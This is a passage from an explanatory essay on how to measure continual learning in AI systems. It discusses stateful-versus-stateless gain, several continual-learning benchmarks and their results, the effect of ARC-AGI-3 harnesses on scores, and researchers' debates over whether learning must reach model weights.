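After question 20 the database changes. One table gets a new name and loses some rows, and a date column splits into a year and a month. The electronics table gains a column of updated prices but keeps the old one, so a query that worked before still runs but returns a plausible, wrong number. The system therefore has to detect that some of what it learned is out of date, while most of it still holds.

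The tasks don't all meet the first criterion equally well. Asawa and colleagues argue that chaining problems from existing benchmarks can't satisfy the criteria, yet their software task uses 19 bug fixes from one such benchmark, SWE-bench, in two public Python libraries. A model may already know from its training how these libraries are organised. With no memory of earlier problems, GPT-5.4 earned about 50% of the maximum on the software task, compared with 14% on the database task. Some of that difference may be due to difficulty, but prior knowledge of the libraries plausibly contributes too.

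### Comparing a system with itself

Even a well-chosen task can't remove prior skill entirely, so Asawa and colleagues run each system in two ways. In the *stateful* run, the system carries its experience from one problem to the next. In the *stateless* run, it starts every problem afresh. The *gain* on problem t is

g(t) = r_stateful(t) − r_stateless(t).

Both runs use the same problem and the same system, so the problem's difficulty and the model's prior skill affect both terms. The difference between them is the effect of the accumulated experience, plus noise.

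In the poker task, the system plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, such as one who calls every bet. Without any memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds in total (the big blind is the standard minimum bet). When it kept a notepad about its opponents, it won only 115, which is 202 fewer. That was still more than the 96 won by GPT-5.4 with a full record of every hand. Ranking systems by total winnings would have placed Sonnet with its notepad above several others, hiding the fact that its notes had made it play much worse.

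Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so the benchmark divides each gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless),

where each term is an average reward. Suppose a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1. Its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Another system averages 0.70 either way and has a gain of 0. The second system is better at the task, and someone who needed the work done tomorrow should choose it. The first system is the one that learned.

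Dividing by the room for improvement exaggerates small changes when the starting score is near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 is a normalised gain of 0.40, even though a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise. Normalised losses also have no lower limit. A system that starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.60 has a normalised gain of −3, which would outweigh several good results in an average.

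A fair comparison needs the same model, tools, instructions and limits on time and queries in both runs, and the tester needs to repeat both. Asawa and colleagues ran most stateful systems five times on each task, but each stateless baseline only once. Judging by their poker totals, GPT-5.4's stateless winnings ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds across four harnesses, even though none of them carried anything from one hand to the next. That range is wider than the study's largest poker gain, 59 big blinds.

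### What the benchmark found

The highest normalised gain was 25.4%. The table shows seven of the twelve systems. The full-history system keeps its entire history in the prompt, which is plain in-context learning. Notepad lets the model write its own notes, Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, shortens its history when it gets too long. Normalised reward measures every system against the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without memory.

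| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
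| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beat the dedicated memory systems on most tasks, which is true of reward but not clearly true of gain, the measure meant to isolate learning. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history in context got more reward than Mem0 on four of six tasks, more than ACE on four and more than the notepad on all six. But with the same model, Mem0 and the full history had almost the same average gain, and each had the larger gain on three tasks. It is safer to conclude that none of the memory systems showed a reliable advantage over keeping the full history.

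The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the normalised gains of two systems that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, calculated from the paper's totals for each task.

| Task | Problems | Full history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Querying the database | 40 | 25.3% | 11.2% |
| Mapping radio channels | 90 | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | 22.6% | 8.0% |
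| Estimating survival from a disease | 20 | 6.9% | 16.5% |
| Playing poker | 120 | 2.8% | −24.5% |

Nearly half of the best system's score comes from the sales task, which has only 12 problems. Without that task, the average would fall from 25.4% to 16.3%.

The systems also failed in different ways. In the sales task, after feedback that it had recently forecast too many king-size bed frames for New York, one system predicted flat sales for the next five years. It concluded from the next round of feedback that it had forecast too few, and switched to growth of about 16% a year. It was reacting to the latest score instead of combining several years of evidence. In the disease task, a system had seen the relevant variables in earlier studies but treated them as belonging to some other study, and submitted the same estimate for 28 groups of patients.

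### Newer results on the same tasks

The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still lists the paper's twelve systems, although the company's other leaderboards include much newer models. Its averages differ somewhat from the paper's, so small differences in rank mean little. The top gain online is 24.1%, shared by the full history and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The notepad with GPT-5.4 gains 15.6% online, compared with 7.8% in the paper.

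Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) report results for newer models in *Routed Continual Learning*. They mixed the benchmark's 301 problems with 97 customer-service conversations from a simulated bank, and didn't tell the system which task each problem came from. In their system, a language model routes each problem to a group of earlier problems that seem related. The table shows normalised reward, averaged over five runs.

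| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories, chosen by the router | Router also chooses the type of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |

These scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, because the mix and order of problems are different. But they qualify the earlier finding about in-context learning. Here, keeping everything in a single history was little better than having no memory, and for Opus 5 it was slightly worse. In the original benchmark each task runs on its own, so the history contains only relevant experience. The tester has in effect sorted the experience for the system, much as a task label does in task-incremental learning.

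Most of the improvement in Philip and colleagues' system comes from the separate histories. The further gain from choosing a type of memory is harder to credit to the system's own learning, because the researchers selected the types while developing on the same benchmark. One type is designed for noisy measurements of things whose identity is uncertain, which closely describes the radio task. Designing a memory around a benchmark also builds in prior skill, and comparing against the stateless run doesn't remove it, because the memory has nothing to process in that run.

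### Controlling how the tasks are related

A low gain is ambiguous if nobody knows whether the earlier tasks could have helped. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building two kinds of task stream. In a *compositional* stream, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In a *naive* stream, earlier tasks are not guaranteed to help.

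A tester might ask a coding system for a function that reads dates in several formats, then for one that removes duplicate customers, and finally for a report that needs both. In a control run, two unrelated exercises would come before the same report. If the system does better on the report after the related exercises than after the unrelated ones, it has probably reused the earlier work. If it does equally well after either pair, it may have benefited from something more general, such as practice with the tools.

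Shu and colleagues tested memory designs on coding, research and language tasks. The naive streams barely distinguished the designs, while the compositional streams showed clearer differences in how well they learned new material. On naive streams and on tasks held out from the stream, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the system worse. A tester who used only compositional streams would miss that harm, because almost everything in memory would be worth retrieving.

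*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) traces one way the harm arises in a 12-round stream of code-repair problems, where several families of problem recur. The researchers kept the stored skills fixed and changed only which problems could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that helped its own family raised or lowered overall performance.

### Comparing ways of updating a system

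*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) keeps the model the same and varies both the update method and the way the world changes. It compares eight methods that rewrite instructions, train the weights on examples or by reinforcement learning, or compress experience into a small add-on.

SDFT did best on the three unrelated domains described earlier, where it protected old skills better than the other methods, but it did badly on changing facts. The researchers gave each method 500 facts that had changed between copies of Wikipedia, or the articles containing them, then tested it on changed facts and on a separate set that had stayed the same throughout. Scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong content. SDFT damaged old knowledge, as its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first update to about 0.15 after the third.

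GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, improved on changed facts by 1.6 points on average without a similar drop on unchanged facts. Cartridges, one of the compression methods, learned almost none of the changes, but it kept the unchanged facts intact and would have looked like one of the best methods on a test of those alone.

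In another experiment, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. GRPO did badly this time, probably because share prices are a noisy reward. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 50%. But the set of future years shrinks with every update, so the rise may partly reflect which years were left. Subtracting the original model's accuracy on those years, as the forward-transfer formula does, would remove that effect.

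The last experiment used chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. A smaller model improved from 0% to 40% on the same chains after training on successful attempts by a stronger model. This improvement shows that the smaller model can learn from good examples, but not that it can learn from its own experience.

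Most of the experiments behind these rankings used one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the rankings could change for larger models. Even so, the reversals between experiments are a reason not to call a method good at continual learning based on only one kind of change.

### What a gain supports

If the runs are well matched and the gain is larger than the noise, the system's experience improved its results on that stream. The gain doesn't show what the system learned.

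A system that improves during a test may have learned local facts. In the radio task, the system receives 90 scans of a frequency band and must report every channel in use, including those that are silent at the moment. It can do well by keeping a list of the channels it has seen. GPT-5.4 with a full history had a normalised gain of 38% on this task, the largest of any system. The improvement is useful, and the stateless system can't match it because it can't detect a silent transmitter, but the list would not help in another city.

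*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) gives examples of specific facts and more general lessons from the database task. One stored fact is that a particular column records times in milliseconds. A more general lesson is that the tables record time in different ways, and a still more general one is to check the level of a category before rewriting a query that returned something odd. Only the last is likely to help with a different database. If the system stores text, a tester can read it, but should also check whether the system uses it.

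A gain is also a net figure. Huang and Ma removed one stored claim at a time from four memory systems and measured the effect on later problems:

Δ(a) = average of [score with all claims − score without claim a].

A claim counted as harmful if the whole 95% confidence interval for Δ was below zero. A claim that had no effect would have about a 2.5% chance of being counted as harmful. Between 11.7% and 32.7% of claims were counted as harmful, depending on the memory system and the task. So a system with a modest gain may have learned a good deal but lost much of the benefit to harmful claims.

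The order of the stream can also produce a gain. Suppose a system classifies photographs from a moving camera into ten categories and is told the right answer after each one. Consecutive photographs usually show the same thing, so the category stays the same 90% of the time. A program that ignores the photograph and repeats the last right answer will score 90%. Its stateless version can only guess and will score 10%, so the normalised gain is (0.90 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.89, even though the program has learned nothing about photographs.

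Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues found this problem in real image streams in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023). Researchers had often measured adaptation by *online accuracy*, a system's accuracy on the next few items in the stream. Hammoud and colleagues showed that classifiers that did not use the images could score very high on this measure by exploiting the order of the labels. Existing continual-learning methods also scored well while retaining little useful information, which suggests that they had picked up the same pattern.

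Their remedy was to test on items slightly further ahead, where the link between neighbouring labels has disappeared. In the camera example, the program's accuracy on photographs 50 steps ahead would be about 10%, no better than guessing. Another check is to shuffle the order. Asawa and colleagues shuffled problems within each stage of a task where they could, but the stages stayed in blocks. A poker player can therefore be right on nearly every hand by assuming that the next opponent will be the same as the last. That may be sensible play, but the gain depends on opponents appearing in blocks.

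### Retention after a delay

Retention, revision and transfer need separate tests. A system that keeps every record word for word may remember well but still repeat outdated facts, while one that relies only on its latest experience will revise quickly but forget what it learned earlier. Either could show a good average gain without having learned anything that applies to new situations.

Most problems in a stream come soon after the experience that helps with them, so the average gain is a poor measure of retention. Asawa and colleagues tried to divide the gain into two parts. The *stability* part comes from the first problem of each new stage, where the system has only older experience to use, and the *plasticity* part comes from the remaining problems. Full history with GPT-5.4 and ACE had almost no stability. However, the database task has only two stages, and nothing comes before the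 first, so its stability is measured on question 21 alone. That question also comes just after the migration, when some of the old knowledge is wrong. A poor result there could mean that the system forgot or that it remembered something that no longer applied.

The poker task is better arranged because the opponent who calls every bet plays hands 1 to 20 and returns for hands 51 to 60. The tester can compare the gain on the first few hands after that opponent returns with the gain at the end of the first meeting. Using gain instead of winnings accounts for differences in the cards dealt.

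The delay should also remove anything the system could keep by accident. *SCLATE* (2026) splits a conversation into sessions on successive simulated days, stops the system's process between sessions and asks the question in the last one, so the answer has to come from whatever the system saved. A tester could add unrelated work between the sessions to see whether new material makes the system forget the old.

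A system that fails after a delay may still have the record it needs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls it *functional forgetting* when a system no longer finds an old memory because newer entries rank above it. The paper proposes checking in turn whether the system preserved the information, retrieved it, used it and did better as a result. For example, a better search would help a system that saved the right column name but never retrieved it, but not one that retrieved the name and ignored it.

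Saved information can also deteriorate. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes streams of problems for which the researchers supplied correct solutions and knew each problem's family. If the system later merged two families in its notes, the error must have come from rewriting the notes, since the original solutions were correct. A single test soon after learning would miss this deterioration.

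### Revision of outdated beliefs

A test of whether a system revises what it has learned needs both facts that have changed and facts that haven't. A system that discards everything after a migration won't repeat old answers, and one that never updates will score perfectly on the facts that stayed the same. The Wikipedia experiment revealed both failures because it scored changed and unchanged facts separately.

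The test should also sort wrong answers by type. If the price of an item has gone from $20 to $25, a system that answers $20 has kept the old price, while one that answers $31 has lost the old price without learning the new one. Both score zero, but only the first has failed to discard outdated information. The stateless run helps here too, because an old answer may come from the model's original training instead of from its experience in the test.

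The tester must decide how much to warn the system about a change. If the tester tells the system that prices have changed, the test measures whether the system can replace a fact. Without a warning, as in the database task, the test also measures whether the system notices the change. If the system fails without a warning, the test is worth repeating with one. If it then succeeds, it was able to revise its belief but had missed the evidence that it needed to.

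### Transfer to unseen tasks

A model can do well on both of the tests above by remembering local facts, so a test of transfer has to use tasks for which those facts are not enough. In the database example, the tester could write a second database with the same kinds of flaws, such as inconsistent units and abandoned columns, but with new tables and names. A model that had learned to check units before adding up prices would have an advantage there over one that had only memorised the old column names.

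*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests a nearer form of transfer, with agents that act in a physical setting. Before attempting each of its 100 advanced tasks, an agent completes two related basic tasks that require far fewer actions. The benchmark also scores agents that attempt the advanced task without this practice. Otherwise, a strong agent that didn't need the practice would appear to have learned from it.

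Agents in this comparison may improve simply because two practice tasks teach them how the controls work. To measure this effect, a third group could first complete two unrelated basic tasks, as in Shu and colleagues' naive streams. Suppose agents succeed on 30% of advanced tasks with no practice, 40% after unrelated practice and 55% after related practice. Ten points of the 25-point gain would then come from general familiarity, and 15 from something specific to the related tasks.

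The tester should freeze the system's memory before the transfer test, or restore the same copy before each new task. Otherwise the system can learn from the first few transfer tasks and do better on the rest because of new learning instead of transfer. Either way, the transfer test is then an out-of-distribution test of what the system learned during the stream and, as usual with such tests, it is difficult to find tasks that are really new to the system.

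## Whether learning without changing weights counts as continual learning

Many of the systems tested in the previous section never changed their weights. GPT-5.4 improved at the radio task because its earlier scans were still in the prompt, and Asawa and colleagues counted the improvement as learning. But the model would start a new session with no information about that radio band. Researchers can describe this as continual learning by the whole system, or as OOD generalisation by a fixed model that is good at using a long prompt.

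### Two descriptions of one system

Let θ stand for the model's weights, h_t for the history in the model's input at step t, and o for the latest observation. The model's response is

a_t = f_θ(h_t, o).

Someone interested in the model alone will point out that θ never changes. The history is just part of the input, so if the model does well in an unfamiliar kind of session, it has generalised out of distribution. Someone interested in the whole system will group the history with the weights and write

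g_t(o) = f_θ(h_t, o).

The function g changes as the history grows. Its output for the same observation may differ between step 1 and step 50, because by step 50 the history includes 49 earlier steps.

Both descriptions predict the same outputs, so no score can show that one is wrong. The usual definition of continual learning doesn't mention weights either. A system with fixed weights can therefore qualify, but only if it keeps what it learns, which depends on where it stores the information.

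### Context, external memory and weights

Suppose an accountant tells an assistant that her firm writes the day before the month, so 3/4 means 3 April. The assistant could store this in three places.

| Where | What changes | What is left after the session | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text in the model's input, and the calculations the model has stored about it | Nothing, unless the software saves it | Space, and interference from other material |
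| External memory | Notes, files or a database outside the model | Whatever the system wrote, if a later session can open it | The system has to find the right entry and use it |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | The change itself, in every session with the updated model | Cost, and damage to other abilities |

If the fact is only in the context, the accountant has to repeat it tomorrow. A saved note spares her that, provided the assistant reads it before processing an invoice. Changing the weights would make the note unnecessary, but it would also affect everyone else using the same copy of the model, including firms that write the month first.

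Information can move between these places. Andrew Lampinen, who studies learning in people and machines, describes several methods in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* In *context distillation*, a developer trains a model to give the same answers without a piece of text as it gave with it, which moves the text's content into the weights. Other methods compress the *KV cache*, the model's stored calculations about its context, so that a later session can load it. A commenter on Lampinen's essay counts in-context learning, memory systems and changes to the weights as forms of continual learning, and the commenter's own paper calls them three "levels".

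A tester can avoid much of the argument over the term "continual learning" by stating what the system retains and for how long. Someone else can check claims such as "the assistant kept the date rule for the rest of the session" or "the assistant still applied the rule a week later, from a saved note."

### Is the boundary artificial?

Lampinen calls the line between in-context learning and learning in the weights artificial. Animals and people also have several memory systems, but these operate over overlapping timescales. Connections between neurons can change over milliseconds or last a lifetime, and memory for events can span anything from less than a minute to many years. In a language model, in-context learning stops at the end of the context, and learning in the weights stops when training does.

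Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google made a more general version of the claim in 2025, called Nested Learning. They treat a model and its training procedure as nested learning problems, each with its own update rate. In an ordinary language model, attention (the mechanism for drawing on earlier text) responds to every new token, while most of the weights stop changing after training. On this view, in-context learning and pretraining are the same sort of process at different speeds. The group's experimental design, Hope, adds components that update at intermediate speeds.

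If they are right, there is no deep reason to reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights. But the two still differ in practice. An ordinary chatbot's context changes during a session, while its weights change only with the next release. Nothing in it updates at a rate in between, so anything the model works out in a session needs an external memory to outlast that session.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent forgetting within a session. Suppose a prompt gives 20 examples of the rule y = 2x followed by 20 of y = 4x, without mentioning that the rule has changed. If a model fits a single line through the origin to all 40 examples, and the x values are the same in both halves, its slope will be

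(20 × 2 + 20 × 4) / 40 = 3,

which is wrong for both rules. If it gives most weight to recent examples, it will get the second rule right and lose the first. It can keep both only if it notices the change and can tell which rule a new question calls for. The 2026 theory paper from the first section, *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, is about effects like these, and they fit Philip and colleagues' finding that a single history of mixed tasks was little better than no memory.

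### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the most prominent test of learning within a session. It is a set of small, turn-based games made by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and isn't told which squares form an object. The player has to act, see what changes, and work out both the rules and what counts as winning. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

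The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than that level's baseline.

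A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a system solved half the games. A typical person also wouldn't score 100%, because people who fail a level don't count towards its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is compatible with ARC Prize's statement that people can solve every game, since each game could be solved by some testers even if most testers got stuck on some games.

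ARC Prize published 25 of the games at launch in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. The main scores, which come from a separate semi-private set, rose quickly.

| Date reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
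| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The launch figure comes from ARC Prize's revised paper on the benchmark, and Zeng and colleagues give it as 0.51%. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less confidence than the September ones.

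A model has the same weights in both harnesses, but what it keeps between actions differs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the Standard harness carries forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's tools for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

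### What the gap between harnesses shows

OpenAI had found a similar gap in July. Its engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so the contribution of each is unknown.

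These results show that the Standard score understates how well the models can learn within a session, and that this learning depends strongly on what the software keeps, much as in the functional forgetting described earlier.

ARC Prize's scores for Astra at each level of reasoning effort give some clues about the cause.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
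| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The familiar comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% is between the best Standard run and the best Adapter run, which used different levels of effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

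Preserved reasoning alone doesn't easily explain the bottom row. If "none" means that Astra produced no private reasoning, the Adapter had little to preserve, and most of the 61.5 points would have to come from the fuller record of the game. Oddly, Astra also did worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that reasons a little leaves its conclusions in the part that the harness deletes, while one that can't reason privately writes more of them in its notes. Comparing the notes from the two runs could test this.

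Some of the gap may also come from an unfamiliar interface. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes that reasoning departs from the training distribution. A low score may partly mean that the model generalises badly to an unfamiliar way of remembering. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it contains everything a player needs, treats all developers alike, and is a condition under which a future general intelligence should succeed. Both harnesses are reasonable, but they measure different things, so their scores shouldn't be compared with each other. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison when it set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%.

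The gap also differs from the gain defined in the previous section, because even the Standard harness keeps some notes and recent moves. ARC Prize could measure the gain by erasing everything between levels in one set of runs, then comparing how many actions later levels take with and without memory. If Astra needed 40 actions on level 4 with its memory and 100 without, its experience of levels 1 to 3 would have saved it 60 actions.

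ARC-AGI-3 falls between the categories set by the three questions for classifying a test. The system is allowed to change through its context, and it gets feedback from each game while it plays. But the benchmark doesn't retest earlier abilities, so a system that forgot level 1 on reaching level 2 would lose no points unless level 2 required the same knowledge. The scores also don't show whether experience of one game helps with the next, or whether the system could play the same game better a day later.

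### Memory outside the context

Other harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 store what the model learns in files and programs. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan with it. They report 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, all with unchanged weights. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. ARC Prize hasn't verified the results. Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026) lists a similar claim for Opus 5 but doesn't state which set of games it refers to.

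Small models can benefit from the same approach. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize to an entry from Tufa Labs in which a small open model stores the game's state as variables in a running Python program. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and the paper prize went to a design that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

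Astra also built tools when ARC Prize ran it in a harness where it could execute code. In the maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one for the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad.

These programs are external memory, so they could outlast the session. Whether they would help later depends on how well they transfer. The route-finding program might be useful in another maze, but a table of the guards' starting positions is useful in only one. A tester could measure transfer by giving Astra an unfamiliar maze along with its saved files, and comparing its performance with that of a copy that has no files.

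### If models generalise badly, where they store learning may matter less

Ilya Sutskever's complaint that models generalise far worse than people applies whether a model stores what it learns in its weights or outside them. If a model needs thousands of examples to pick up a skill, letting it keep notes won't make it learn quickly.

Sutskever bases this view on a mismatch between models' test scores and their usefulness. In his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second, even though such models do well on hard programming tests. He suspects that developers choose training tasks with the public tests in mind. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and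 also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the broadest version of this view. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game's rules.

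Sutskever could reply that this efficiency came after an enormous amount of training, which may have included similar games. Twenty-five similar games had been public since March, and a developer could easily have built more like them. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. So Astra has shown that a model can learn quickly within a session in one unfamiliar-looking format. The result doesn't show how far that ability extends or how many examples the training took.

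### Whether learning on the job must reach the weights

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a model's experience has to end up in its weights. He first sets out the opposing view, which is that training may be hugely inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, the user's concern is how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a developer could one day fit six months of work into the model's context.

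Patel doubts that training on practice tasks will produce such a model. Developers need tasks with checkable answers and what he calls "grindability", the chance to run many attempts in parallel on identical copies of a problem. Code has both. Ordering something from a website is easy to check, but a retailer will block a thousand automated shoppers. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use computers than to program. Winning a court case or an election is even harder to practise, since nobody can rerun one with a single decision changed. A model would have to learn such skills from a small amount of messy experience, which it mostly gets after release.

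He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may get worse with long contexts because they are trained on short contexts and then served long ones. Patel infers that if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to carry over from office exercises to running a company, though he allows that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, because Amodei's explanation is about length and provides little evidence about whether skills carry over to a different subject. If the explanation is correct, developers can reduce the problem by training on longer contexts.

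Patel also argues that almost nothing models learn while serving users improves them, even though he estimates that running models for users takes 30–50% of a developer's computing. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. A context can't keep growing as the model learns from more users. People compress their experience instead of keeping all of it, and he thinks this helps them generalise.

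The strongest reply is that compression doesn't have to happen in the weights. Compaction shortens a long history, and Astra wrote dense notes in its own shorthand, such as an ordered list of which parts of a mechanism to extend and retract. Both forms of compression came with good results on new games. But a model can only use written notes by loading them back into its context, and Lampinen points out that no model can fit an unlimited number there. If a million users each teach an assistant something different, the assistant has to search all the notes for the relevant ones, while an update to the weights might capture what the lessons have in common.

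An update that reaches every user could spread one customer's mistakes or secrets to the others, and the results of earlier safety tests might no longer apply, as the Oxford commentary warned. Separate weights for each customer would avoid some of these problems, but Lampinen lists both this and frequent updating as currently expensive and technically awkward.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

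Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further than Patel, arguing that a model with fixed weights can't do real continual learning however long its context, and that imitating people who learn won't teach it to do so.

A learning algorithm may change its weights millions of times as it gains experience. He reasons that a model trained to imitate the algorithm's behaviour would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes with its own weights fixed, using only the calculations it performs on its context.

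Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. Someone trains a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model will fail. Concepts in linear algebra build on each other, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. A language model produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. If understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes more sequential steps than the model has layers, the model can't do it. A student's brain would change as she read the textbooks, and after a few weeks she would understand the later chapters.

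Critics reply that a model can reason in writing for any number of steps, because the result of its last layer becomes a token that its first layer reads on the next pass. The model might write an explanation of matrices suited to its own use, then build on it in later passes. Reinforcement learning could reward notes that help. On this view, the stored calculations about the context serve much the same function as updated weights.

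Byrnes answers that the model's notes just add more textbook material to its context. Good explanations of matrices were there from the start, and the model still has to make sense of them within one pass. The critics think notes a model has learned to write for itself could be much easier for it to use than a book written for people. Some add that an AI could automate a great deal of research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, since it already knows the established concepts.

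The two sides disagree about how many layers of new concepts a model can build on top of each other in its context, which they could measure. ARC-AGI-3 gives the critics a little support. Astra invented a notation for each game and used it to plan, so a model's notes can clearly carry new knowledge forward. But ARC Prize designed the games to need only basic ideas, and rotating or lengthening a coloured bar is not a new concept to a model trained on much of the internet. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. A smaller version would be feasible with the first design in the section on OOD tests. A researcher could invent a subject in which each concept depends on the last, train a small model on data without it, and test how many of the successive concepts the model can learn from a textbook in its context.

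### Learning that never stops

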